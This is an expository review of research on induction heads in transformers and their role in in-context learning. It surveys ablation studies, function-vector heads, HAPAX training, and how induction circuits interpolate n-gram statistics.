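"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" hypothesizes that large transformers contain circuits that work much like the two-layer circuit but accept approximate matches, and that these circuits implement most in-context learning in large models. Given [A′][B′] … [A], such a circuit would predict [B], where A′ resembles A and B′ resembles B. The paper measures in-context learning as the difference in loss between tokens early and late in the context. The hypothesis could therefore be false even if a large model had many heads that pass the repeated-token test, because those heads might not account for most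 of that difference.

Olsson et al. published before the evidence was conclusive so that other researchers could build on their work. They also expected indirect evidence to become common in interpretability and wanted to establish a norm of reporting it.

### Six arguments and their grades

Olsson and colleagues made six arguments and graded each separately for small attention-only models, small models with MLPs, and large models. They also separated the claim that induction heads contribute some in-context learning from the claim that they contribute most of it. The first six rows below give the grades for "most", with a dash where they gave none.

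| Argument | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form when the token-loss difference jumps | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Making the heads easier to form moves the jump | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads lowers the token-loss difference | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
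| Some induction heads also do more abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility |
| The mechanism found in the weights should help with context | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones in every measurement | – | – | Analogy |
| **Overall, for "most"** | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |
| **Overall, for "some"** | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |

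The overall grade in each column is the highest grade that any single argument received, so several weak arguments don't add up to a strong one. For large models, the "medium" grade for the claim that induction heads drive most in-context learning is based entirely on the coincidence in timing, and most of those models had only one snapshot inside the window. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" still describes the whole case as "relatively strong, though not conclusive", which seems fair for small models but generous for large ones.

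Olsson and colleagues graded the argument from the weights as much stronger evidence that induction heads drive some in-context learning than that they drive most of it. An induction head looks up earlier cases and copies what came next. This is a form of nearest-neighbour prediction, which improves with more examples. Such a head must therefore help with later tokens at least some of the time, but we can't infer from this how much of the total in-context learning it accounts for. For the two-layer attention-only model, Olsson and colleagues also argued by elimination. The only other explanation they could see was ordinary copying heads, but one-layer models have those too and don't gain much token-loss difference.

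### Removing heads one at a time

The researchers considered their ablations by far the strongest evidence. They ran more than 50,000, testing the same few hundred heads repeatedly over the course of training. Each ablation removed one head from one snapshot of a small model and measured the loss on 10,000 texts. The six attention-only models, with one to six layers of 12 heads, have 252 heads in total, so ablating every head in 200 snapshots of each model alone makes 50,400 ablations.

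For each removal, they set one head's output to zero and forced all the other heads to keep the attention patterns they had in the intact model. In an attention-only model, this makes the effect of a removal easy to interpret, because the logits are a sum, apart from a final rescaling:

logits = contribution of the current token + contributions of all the heads

The current token's own contribution can't depend on earlier text, so anything the model gains from context must come through the attention heads. Removing a head while holding the attention patterns fixed subtracts exactly the terms that involve that head.

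Fixing the patterns can also make a previous-token head look unimportant, even though the circuit needs it to form the induction head's attention pattern. If a researcher removes the previous-token head in this way, the induction head still attends to the right place because its pattern comes from the intact model.

From the start of the phase change to the end of training, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the token-loss difference in the small attention-only models. The researchers also used the same 10,000 tokens to compare how removing each head changed the model's predictions with how the phase change had altered them. Removing an induction head tended to undo the phase change, making the model worse at tokens it had learned to predict during that window and better at those it had begun to get wrong.

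Removing most other heads *increased* the token-loss difference, which is surprising if the difference measures an ability. Olsson and colleagues explained that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or from the context. When removing a head damages that general knowledge, context can partly compensate, and it can do so more fully late in a text. For example, if a removal raises the loss from 4.0 to 4.3 nats at the 50th token and from 3.6 to 3.7 at the 500th, the model has become worse at both positions, yet the difference has grown from 0.4 to 0.6. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* also cautions against reading a larger difference as better in-context learning, and so reports losses at each position alongside the difference.

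In models with MLPs, the effects of individual heads don't simply add up, because an MLP responds to combinations of inputs. Removing a head might disrupt an MLP that had merely adapted to the head's usual output, which would make the head look more important than it is. An MLP might also use two heads but need only one of them, so that removing either alone would make it look unimportant. Redundant heads can hide each other's importance in attention-only models too, since the final rescaling partly compensates for a missing head. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" therefore treats the ablations as only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning in small models with MLPs.

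They also reported exceptions they couldn't explain. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the token-loss difference from removing the others. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that was not an induction head developed in the second half of training, and removing it also resembled reversing the phase change.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" did not include ablations of the large models, so the most persuasive kind of evidence was missing for the models that the hypothesis was about. The paper estimates that the compute needed to remove every head in turn grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, so a model ten times larger needs about 21 times as much.

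### Heads that translate and match patterns

For large models, Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads that did something harder than copying. They presented three heads from their 13-billion-parameter model:

| Head | Layer (of 40) | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

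(The paper's text puts the pattern-matching head in layer 26, which contradicts its own table.)

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined a translation head on a sentence about a temple, written in English, then French, then German. As the model read the later versions, the head attended to the word in the earlier ones that should come next in meaning. It moved through the earlier versions only roughly in order, because word order and the number of tokens per word differed between the languages. The head didn't always directly raise the right word's logit, but on balance its direct effects favoured the correct translation.

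The pattern-matching head had to deal with lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2". Each line contained a month or a colour, then an animal or a fruit, then a label:

- month and animal: 0
- month and fruit: 1
- colour and animal: 2
- colour and fruit: 3

Exact matching helps little here. Every label follows a colon, so a head that matched only the current token would find a match on every earlier line. Matching the last two tokens could be worse, because after "January bird:" it would favour the label of "gray bird", which is 2, when the answer is 0. The pattern-matching head attended mainly to "April fish", which has the right label but shares no words with "January bird". Over a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention from the colons went to the correct positions. A head that spread its attention evenly over the earlier labels would put about 25% there, since the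 four categories were chosen at random.

Olsson and colleagues suggested two reasons why one head might do both kinds of task. Literal copying could be a special case of a more general algorithm, just as translating English into English is copying. Or the head might copy literally when it reads tokens directly, and match by meaning when it reads the output of earlier layers that represent an English word and its French equivalent similarly. If the second explanation is right, much of the difficult part of translation happens in those earlier layers, and crediting the translation to the induction head would be misleading.

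These examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than the test measures, but they can't show how much more. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" calls them anecdotal, and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, both found the heads and designed the pattern task. The researchers also didn't remove the translation head to see whether the model could still translate, so it's unclear whether translation depended on it.

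### From small models to large ones

The last argument extrapolates from the other five to large models. The phase change looked much the same in models of every size with more than one layer. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argues that if the mechanism were different in large models, at least one of the measurements would be expected to show it, and none did.

The paper does contain some modest signs of a difference between small and large models. Induction heads sat relatively earlier in the deepest models, and the scores separated them from other heads less sharply in large models. Models with more than 16 layers also had a few heads that attended to the right token but lowered its logit, so they failed the copying half of the definition. None of this shows that a different mechanism had taken over, but large models evidently contained kinds of heads that small ones lacked.

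The main alternative explanation in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" starts from the same observation. Heads in different layers can do things together other than induction, and above some model size, other combinations that form in the same window could together account for more of the improvement than induction heads do. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 pairs in which one head could feed another, whereas the 13-billion-parameter model has about 1.2 million.

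Nearly all the evidence from large models would look the same under this alternative. Induction heads would still form at the same point in training, the token-loss difference would still jump, and some induction heads might still translate. Removing the induction heads from a large model and measuring how much in-context learning remained would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the researchers had no such ablations.

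They also warned against crediting induction heads with all of the token-loss difference that forms during the phase change. They thought their case was stronger for the phase change than for the end of training, when other mechanisms could have developed.

Two earlier results from other groups seemed to conflict with the hypothesis. In 2021, O'Connor and Andreas found that keeping only the nouns in a model's context could lower its loss, which is odd if the model relies on repeated sequences. Olsson and colleagues replied that this happened only in models retrained on the altered text, and that the differences were small. Also in 2021, Xie and colleagues found that LSTMs, an older kind of network, beat transformers at in-context learning on artificial data. Olsson and colleagues suspected that this data suited LSTMs, since transformers do better on natural text. Both replies are reasonable,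 but Olsson and colleagues ran no experiments to test them.

### A score that hardly changes with size

The token-loss difference was nearly constant across model sizes, at about 0.4 nats. Olsson and colleagues called this one of the stranger observations in their paper, because they would have expected larger models to learn more from context.

To test whether the choice of positions was responsible, they compared the loss at the 8,192nd token, the last in the models' context, with the loss at various earlier tokens. The amount of in-context learning still varied only slightly between models, and by some of these definitions small models did slightly more of it. The result therefore didn't depend on choosing the 50th and 500th tokens. But every version of the measure was still one loss subtracted from another, so the check couldn't show whether using a difference was itself a problem.

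*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* offers the explanation that 0.4 nats is harder to gain from a lower starting point. A large model has already made the easy predictions by the 50th token, so what it still has to learn from the context is harder. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't know why greater ability and greater difficulty should cancel out so neatly.

The constant score might have been a sign of a problem with the measure. Brown and colleagues had reported with GPT-3 that the ability to do tasks such as arithmetic can change abruptly with model size, and a score that stays the same across model sizes can't be measuring that kind of ability. The score also leaves out the advantage that large models gain in the first ten tokens. Some of that advantage may come from knowing more about the world, but some may come from making better use of a very short context, which is also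 in-context learning. An account of most of the token-loss difference could therefore explain most of what small and large models have in common, but not what makes large models better at learning from a prompt.

### Claims that can fail separately

Because Olsson and colleagues graded the evidence separately for six combinations of claim and model type, later researchers could reject one and keep the others. If removing the induction heads from a large model barely changed its token-loss difference, the claim that they drive most in-context learning would fail for that model. The ablation results for small attention-only models would still hold, and so would the definition of an induction head, which doesn't mention in-context learning. Critics could also see from the grades that the claim that attracted the most interest had the least direct support.

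The grades did not distinguish between the two senses of in-context learning. Apart from the translation and pattern-matching examples, the evidence was about token-loss difference, but many readers took the conclusion to be about few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt, who later tested few-shot learning directly, cited the 2022 paper among the sources of a "prevailing view" that induction heads are the key mechanism behind it.

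## Later experiments on in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues did not remove any heads from large models and hardly tested few-shot learning. The first studies to address these gaps seemed to support the view that induction heads are important for in-context learning.

In 2023, Bansal and colleagues studied OPT-66B, a Meta model with 66 billion parameters. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) summarise the results in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. Removing up to 70% of the attention heads and 20% of the MLP layers reduced the model's accuracy only slightly. Many of the same heads were important across different tasks and numbers of examples in the prompt, and some of them had high prefix-matching scores. This shows only that the important heads overlapped with the induction heads, because Bansal and colleagues didn't test what the induction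 heads themselves contributed.

### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova tested this in Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with those heads' average outputs on ordinary English. As a control, they did the same to random heads from the same layers.

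Their main tasks used patterns that the models were unlikely to know from training. In one, a sequence of four letters had the label "Foo" if two letters alternated, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if the letters were random. In another, a fruit followed by an animal had one label, and a piece of furniture followed by a profession had the other. The examples never shared a word with the question, so the model had to match words by category. A harder version had four kinds of pair and four labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the result for random heads in brackets.

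| Model and task | Examples | Intact | Top 1% removed | Top 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, alternating letters | 10 | 91.3 | 59.7 (85.9) | 51.5 (79.7) |
| Llama, word pairs, two labels | 10 | 99.4 | 96.2 (99.3) | 69.4 (98.3) |
| Llama, word pairs, four labels | 20 | 78.3 | 55.2 (76.5) | 40.8 (71.4) |
| InternLM, alternating letters | 10 | 88.1 | 73.4 (86.9) | 72.5 (84.1) |
| InternLM, word pairs, two labels | 10 | 95.6 | 90.0 (94.6) | 89.1 (96.3) |
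| InternLM, word pairs, four labels | 20 | 77.3 | 67.9 (76.8) | 41.3 (73.1) |

Removing about ten heads from Llama lowered its score on the alternating-letters task by 31.6 percentage points, where guessing would score 50%. This is the drop of "up to ~32%" in the paper's abstract. Removing 3% of the heads lowered the score by as much as 39.8 points.

On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much better a model did with ten examples than with none. When the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the top 1% of Llama's induction heads cut this benefit by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On sentiment classification, removing the induction heads cut the benefit by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without. On hate-speech detection, however, there was no clear difference between removing induction heads and removing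 random ones.

Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier, including the labels. In Llama, blocking this attention in 1% of heads lowered accuracy on the alternating letters to 65.3%, nearly as low as removing the heads did. In InternLM, blocking hurt performance more than removal did. Crosbie and Shutova concluded that the heads depend on this attention pattern. But a blocked head still has to attend to something, so it may add misleading information where a removed head adds only an average. The block would also impair a head just as much if it used the labels for something other than copying.

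All of these tasks were extractive, since the correct label appeared among the examples and the model could copy it. The experiments also selected heads by a single score. If some of those heads also had another function, removing them would disrupt it too, and the resulting drop in performance would look like evidence for induction.

### Function-vector heads

By then, researchers had a candidate mechanism for abstractive tasks, whose answers can't be copied from the prompt. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo". Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) independently found that a model represents such a task compactly as a vector. Adding this "function vector" to the model's computation on a different prompt can make it perform the task even without useful examples. The attention heads that carry the vector are called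 function-vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt found these heads with a procedure from Todd's group:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for one task and average a head's output. The prompts ask different questions, so the average mostly reflects what they have in common, which is the task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, giving prompts such as "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:".
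3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1.

The head's score is

P(correct answer, shuffled prompt with the averaged output) − P(correct answer, shuffled prompt)

If the shuffled prompt gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.05 and the averaged output raises it to 0.15, the head scores 0.10 on that prompt. The head's final score is the average of these scores over many tasks and prompts.

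As a check, Yin and Steinhardt summed the averaged outputs of the top 2% of heads and added the total to the residual stream a third of the way through the model. In most of their models, this recovered most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

Induction heads are identified by where they attend on random tokens, whereas function-vector heads are identified by showing that they improve few-shot answers. Comparing the two on few-shot accuracy therefore favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks to find the heads and to test them, which prevents the selection from being fitted to particular tasks but doesn't remove this advantage.

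### Separating the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt compared the heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. They removed between 1% and 20% of each model's heads, again by replacing their outputs with averages, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt.

The first experiment removed the highest-ranked heads of each type, function-vector heads and induction heads. Removing function-vector heads did more damage, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random ones, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova. The two effects converged as more heads were removed, possibly because the two sets increasingly overlapped.

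They therefore repeated the experiment "with exclusion". When removing induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors, and when removing function-vector heads, they skipped the top 2% for induction. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now hurt few-shot accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still hurt it badly.

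In the smallest model, Pythia-70M, the two kinds of head had similar effects. Its function-vector scores were also very low, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small to develop function-vector heads. Most of the detailed work on induction heads had been done on small models, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

The result reversed for token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed it more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. This change also answers the objection that other heads might have taken over from the missing induction heads in the few-shot result, because it shows that the ablation did disable something.

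In the models with fewer than 160 million parameters, neither kind of removal affected token-loss difference much more than removing random heads did. This is surprising because Olsson and colleagues found their best evidence in small models. However, they removed one head at a time while holding attention patterns fixed, and their clearest results came from models without MLPs.

### Heads that change during training

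Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through eight snapshots of each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, and their scores kept rising after that. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. They found no heads that changed in the other direction.

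Yin and Steinhardt proposed two explanations for why some function-vector heads lose their high induction scores during training. Induction may be a stepping stone, a simpler mechanism that a head abandons once it has learned something better. Or these heads may combine induction with other mechanisms, so that their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. The first explanation doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. The second is hard to reconcile with the ablations, in which function-vector heads without strong induction scores mattered a great deal. Yin and Steinhardt preferred the first explanation but called it a conjecture, and suggested testing it by removing induction heads during training.

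### Training without credit for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, used a training method called HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Training normally lowers a model's average loss over all tokens. HAPAX leaves out of that average each token that completes a pair already seen in the same context. If "Mrs Dursley" appears twice, the model still reads both, but its prediction of the second "Dursley" doesn't count toward the loss.

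The researchers had first tried more direct methods, which failed. When they penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. When they reset the weights of any head that scored above 0.3 for prefix matching, a 160-million-parameter model ended up with about three times as many high-scoring heads as usual. Training on ordinary text evidently puts strong pressure on models to copy.

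The main experiment trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% below the standard model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 0.8 for prefix matching, compared with 12 in the standard model, and there was no sudden change when that head formed.

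Excluding so many tokens could have harmed the model simply by giving it less to learn from. To check, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model with the same number of tokens excluded at random. After 5,000 steps, it repeated random tokens with 93.5% accuracy, against 93.7% for the standard model and 13.3% for HAPAX. They didn't continue this control to the end of training.

HAPAX did much worse on extractive tasks. With five examples per prompt, accuracy at choosing the first of five words fell from 95.6% to 17.1%, and accuracy at picking out a person's name fell from 72.0% to 19.9%. HAPAX did significantly better on only one of the 28 extractive tasks.

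On the 34 abstractive tasks, the standard model averaged 20.6% and HAPAX 19.5%. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance and a model can copy it. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran a second evaluation that kept the correct answer out of the examples. The standard model then scored 15.1% and HAPAX 22.1%.

| Type of task | Standard | HAPAX | Standard, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
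|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8 tasks) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

HAPAX's lead in the second evaluation probably overstates its ability. Its training excluded predictions where copying gives the right answer but still counted those where copying gives the wrong one, such as "Mrs Potter" after "Mrs Dursley". HAPAX therefore removes the incentive to copy and also trains the model not to. Consistent with this, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the standard model.

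Keeping the answer out of the examples favours a model that avoids repetition. If a sentiment task has only the labels "positive" and "negative", every example must have the label that is wrong for the query, so such a model will tend towards the right one. HAPAX scored 36.8% on sentiment in this evaluation, and the standard model scored 2.7%. When the answer was allowed in the examples, HAPAX scored 17.4% and the standard model 64.6%.

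The tasks on word forms are more convincing. HAPAX turned verbs into the past tense with 78.2% accuracy, against 55.3% for the standard model, and avoiding repetition can't by itself produce a past tense. The standard model may have scored lower because it copied answers from the examples, so the gap doesn't show that induction hinders learning, but HAPAX could clearly do the task. It also did better with five examples than with one on most tasks, which suggests that it was using them.

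Most of the evidence comes from one training run per condition at 1 billion parameters. The current version of the paper, from 2026, adds two more runs of each 1-billion-parameter model on different hardware, which showed similar patterns. It also adds two 2.8-billion-parameter models. On abstractive tasks, HAPAX scored 25.2% and the other model 23.0%; with the answer kept out, they scored 30.3% and 18.4%. All these models are weak by current standards, and on some tasks both versions scored close to zero.

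A bigger limitation is that HAPAX reduced induction but did not eliminate it. The final model still had roughly a third of the standard model's accuracy at random repetition, apparently more than it had at step 5,000. A stricter version also excluded pairs that merely resembled earlier ones, such as the same word with and without a space before it. This cut accuracy at random repetition by 89%, but average abstractive accuracy fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the answer kept out. Either abstractive learning needs some approximate copying, or the model suffered from losing more than half its training signal. Without a matching control that used random exclusions, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

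### More induction in training, and models that reuse layers

If induction drives few-shot learning, training that encourages induction should improve few-shot learning. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) tested this by inserting random sequences of 20 tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, into ordinary training text. Other versions used reversed copies or a mixture of forward and reversed copies. The chance of an insertion before each natural passage started at 50% and fell steadily to zero over training. Sabry and Belz trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using the same amount of compute for every model of a given size.

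The extra copying brought no consistent benefit. The 1-billion-parameter models scored within noise of each other on 14 standard benchmarks. On 19 smaller tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing one from a list, the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best. Models trained only on natural text also predicted held-out text better at every size.

Sabry and Belz conclude that strengthening a mechanism doesn't make a model depend on it. But their largest models are a poor test of this, because the inserted sequences didn't clearly strengthen induction in them. The natural-text model had higher early peaks in its induction scores, and 12 of its selected heads had positive scores, compared with 6 in the model trained with forward copies. The inserted sequences also replaced natural text, which could have offset any benefit.

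Sabry and Belz's ablations show that induction heads can still matter. In the natural-text model with 1 billion parameters, removing the top induction heads lowered the average score on the 19 tasks by 19.5%, while removing random heads lowered it by 4.0%. In the model trained with forward copies, removing the top induction heads lowered the score by 14.5%. Sabry and Belz describe removing the top 2% of heads in each layer, but they always removed at least one per layer, which is about 4% of all heads in a model this size. They don't report excluding function-vector heads from the ablation, and several of the tasks were extractive, so this result is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's.

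In October 2026, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* repeated the ablations with exclusion on its ordinary, grown and looped (layer-reusing) models, all 3-billion-parameter designs. The grown model went from four layers to 36 by repeatedly duplicating its middle four. As with token-loss difference, removing a larger share of the induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads in all three models.

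Ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads that were already strong when the model had only four layers, so duplication had spread a mechanism that forms early. How much a model relies on induction may therefore depend partly on its design, though the researchers trained each design only once.

### What token-loss difference measures

Şahin and colleagues also used their models to test the 2022 measure. The standard model's token-loss difference jumped early in training, as in 2022, while HAPAX's got worse even as its abstractive ability developed. They then recalculated the measure using only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token completed a repeated pair. The standard model's jump disappeared, and its score was statistically indistinguishable from HAPAX's.

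This is good evidence that the jump mostly reflects exact copying, which is often useful because nearly a third of tokens complete a repeated pair. However, the restricted measure is itself biased against models that copy, because it leaves out the places where copying gives the right answer but keeps those where copying gives the wrong one.

The 2026 ablations also show how subtracting one loss from another can mislead. When the researchers removed 9% of the ordinary model's heads, the damage from losing function-vector heads appeared early in a text and then levelled off. The damage from losing induction heads grew with position but remained smaller, even late in the text. Yet token-loss difference fell further when the induction heads were removed. Damage that is equal at the two positions being compared cancels out, so the measure is sensitive to heads whose importance grows through a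 text and can miss heads that matter more throughout.

### What remains of the 2022 claim

Induction heads have a well-established role in copying, and they probably contribute to extractive tasks as well. Crosbie and Shutova's ablations and the HAPAX results both support this, but the ablations may have removed some function-vector heads too, and HAPAX changed the training of the whole model. Repeating the ablations on the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks while leaving function-vector heads intact would help show how much of the damage came from losing induction.

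Yin and Steinhardt ran ablations in models with up to 7 billion parameters and found evidence, which Olsson and colleagues had lacked, that induction heads are linked to token-loss difference in these models. Because of what token-loss difference measures, this evidence mostly links induction heads to copying.

The claim that induction heads drive most few-shot learning has not held up in models above 1 billion parameters. The best defence of the claim is that Olsson and colleagues proposed something broader than exact copying. They expected large models to match by meaning, and a test on random tokens can miss heads that do this, such as the concept induction heads that Feucht and colleagues later described. Some function-vector heads might also perform a form of induction, in which case excluding them from the set of induction heads attributes their contribution to the wrong mechanism.

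A broader definition of induction heads may be right, but it makes the claim that they drive in-context learning much harder to test. If any head that uses earlier examples counts as an induction head, the claim explains very little. Critics can also point out that their most important result doesn't depend on function-vector heads being the right explanation. Once a small set of heads was spared, removing the heads that pass the standard induction test did little more harm than removing random ones.

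It is less clear whether few-shot learning needs induction heads in order to develop. The best evidence that it does comes from the Pythia models, where few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads were strong. However, some of that early improvement could have come from copying answers from the examples. When the answer was kept out of the examples, Şahin and colleagues found that abstractive ability emerged at about the same time with HAPAX as without it. In their two extra runs, both kinds of model stayed below 3% until step 3,000, well after the standard models' token-loss difference had jumped.

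Abstractive learning therefore doesn't require the abrupt formation of strong induction heads, but it might still require weak ones, or the previous-token heads that induction builds on. In Şahin and colleagues' standard model, removing two previous-token heads brought accuracy close to zero, while the HAPAX model's accuracy declined more gradually. To rule out any developmental role for induction, researchers would need a model that learns abstractive tasks without ever acquiring induction, and HAPAX didn't produce one.

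## Forms of induction beyond exact copying

In its simplest form, an induction head matches one token and copies one token. Redwood Research reported in 2022 that real heads respond more strongly to longer matches, but researchers did not work out how a head might weigh long matches against short ones until 2026.

### Longer matches

Predicting the next token often requires matching more than just the last one. A text can continue in dozens of ways after "the", and the words before "the" help narrow them down. N-gram models, an older kind of language model, use this context by counting what has followed the last one, two or more tokens. The basic induction head is like an n-gram model that uses only one token of context and takes all its counts from the prompt.

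Transformers can learn to use more than one token of context. When Edelman and colleagues made each symbol depend on the previous two, their models first learned to use symbol frequencies, then one-token contexts, then two-token contexts. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) found that transformers trained on artificial languages solved their task with "n-gram heads", which it also called higher-order induction heads. It then built such heads into models of ordinary text. This lowered the transformer's perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss, by 6.7%, equivalent to lowering the loss by about 0.07 nats. In another architecture, heads that matched contexts of several lengths lowered perplexity about four times as much as heads that matched a single token. Longer matches therefore help with natural text, although adding heads by hand doesn't show that ordinary models develop them.

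Longer matches are rarer, so a model that uses only exact two-token matches will often find none. When it does find one, it gives zero probability to every continuation that hasn't already followed those two tokens. Designers of n-gram models dealt with this by smoothing, which combines evidence from long and short contexts. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) proved that a two-layer induction circuit can do something very similar.

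For two-token contexts, their circuit has two heads in the first layer. One copies the previous token into each position, and the other copies the token before that. A head in the second layer then compares the last two tokens of the text with the two tokens that preceded each earlier position. Every agreement adds to that position's score, and softmax turns sums into products, so

weight of an earlier position = *e*^(β₁ × *recent* + β₂ × *older*)

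where *recent* is 1 if the more recent tokens agree and 0 otherwise, and *older* is the same for the older tokens. The head copies the token at each position in proportion to its weight. Previous analyses had assumed very large values of β, which leave only the exact matches. D'Angelo and colleagues asked what happens at moderate values.

Take the sequence

D A B E A C F A C G A C D A

The last two tokens are D A. That pair has occurred once before, followed by B, so the two-token context favours B. The token A alone has occurred four times before, followed by B once and by C three times, so the one-token context favours C.

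Suppose each matching token multiplies a position's weight by 4, which means β₁ and β₂ are both about 1.39. The B after D A gets a weight of 16. The three Cs get 4 each, or 12 in total. The eight remaining positions match on neither token and get 1 each. The first two positions don't count, because they lack two preceding tokens. The weights add up to 36, so B gets a probability of 16/36, or 0.44, and C gets 12/36, or 0.33.

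| Each matching token multiplies the weight by | B | C | A | D, E, F and G together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With a multiplier of 1, the head ignores context and gives each token a probability equal to its frequency. With a multiplier of 100, it nearly always follows the exact match. If the sequence had started with H instead of D, there would be no earlier D A to find, and a multiplier of 100 would give C a probability of 0.74 and B 0.25. The head falls back on the one-token evidence without a separate rule.

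Two classical methods resemble the circuit. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, from 1980, mixes the predictions of short and long contexts in fixed proportions. Katz back-off, from 1987, uses the longest context that has occurred before. Like Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, the circuit mixes predictions, but the proportions depend on how many matches of each kind the text contains. It also counts positions where only the older token matches, which neither classical method does.

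A start token offers a second way to smooth. In the circuit that D'Angelo and colleagues constructed, attending to the start token adds a little probability to every token equally, as if the model had seen each continuation α extra times:

probability of a token = (times it followed this context + α) / (times this context occurred + α × vocabulary size)

With seven letters and α equal to 1, a single earlier D A B gives B a probability of 2/8 and every other letter 1/8. In this circuit, attention to the start token makes the prediction less confident when there is little evidence, whereas in the 2021 models it seemed to be only a way for heads to do nothing.

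D'Angelo and colleagues tested the theory on sequences of five symbols. When contexts with the same recent token tended to have similar continuations, a hand-built circuit with two adjustable numbers predicted as well as fully trained transformers, including a standard one with MLPs. All of them predicted better than smoothing that only added a constant. As the theory predicted, the trained models spread their attention over full and partial matches, with more weight on agreement in the recent token.

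Sequences built from five symbols are much simpler than English, and the proof covers only a simplified two-layer transformer. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, provides some evidence from natural text by measuring the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, an open model, on passages from four novels. In 107 heads, a one-token match raised attention at least threefold, and in 101 of these the effect grew by a factor of at least 1.5 as the match lengthened. But match length can't be the only influence, because a rule that always chose the earlier occurrence with the longest match agreed with the model's best copying heads only about half the time.

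Soft matching is a better explanation of the original heads, not a new kind of head. The basic induction head is the special case where only one token matters and β is very large. The theory also fits Redwood's finding that the heads in its two-layer model used the two tokens before the current one.

### Copying whole words

A tokenizer may split "cardinals" into "card" and "inals". An ordinary induction head would help copy "card" and then "inals" at the next position. Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that copy the whole word at once. They call these concept induction heads, to distinguish them from token induction heads.

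They reasoned that a head that copies whole words should carry information about a word's second token before the model has produced the first. Their prompts repeated a run of random tokens followed by a multi-token name. They took one head's output from just before the name's second appearance and patched it into a prompt whose first half they had replaced with other tokens. They then supplied the name's first token and measured how much the patch raised the probability of the second. They identified token induction heads with the version of this test described earlier, which uses random tokens and measures the probability of the very next token.

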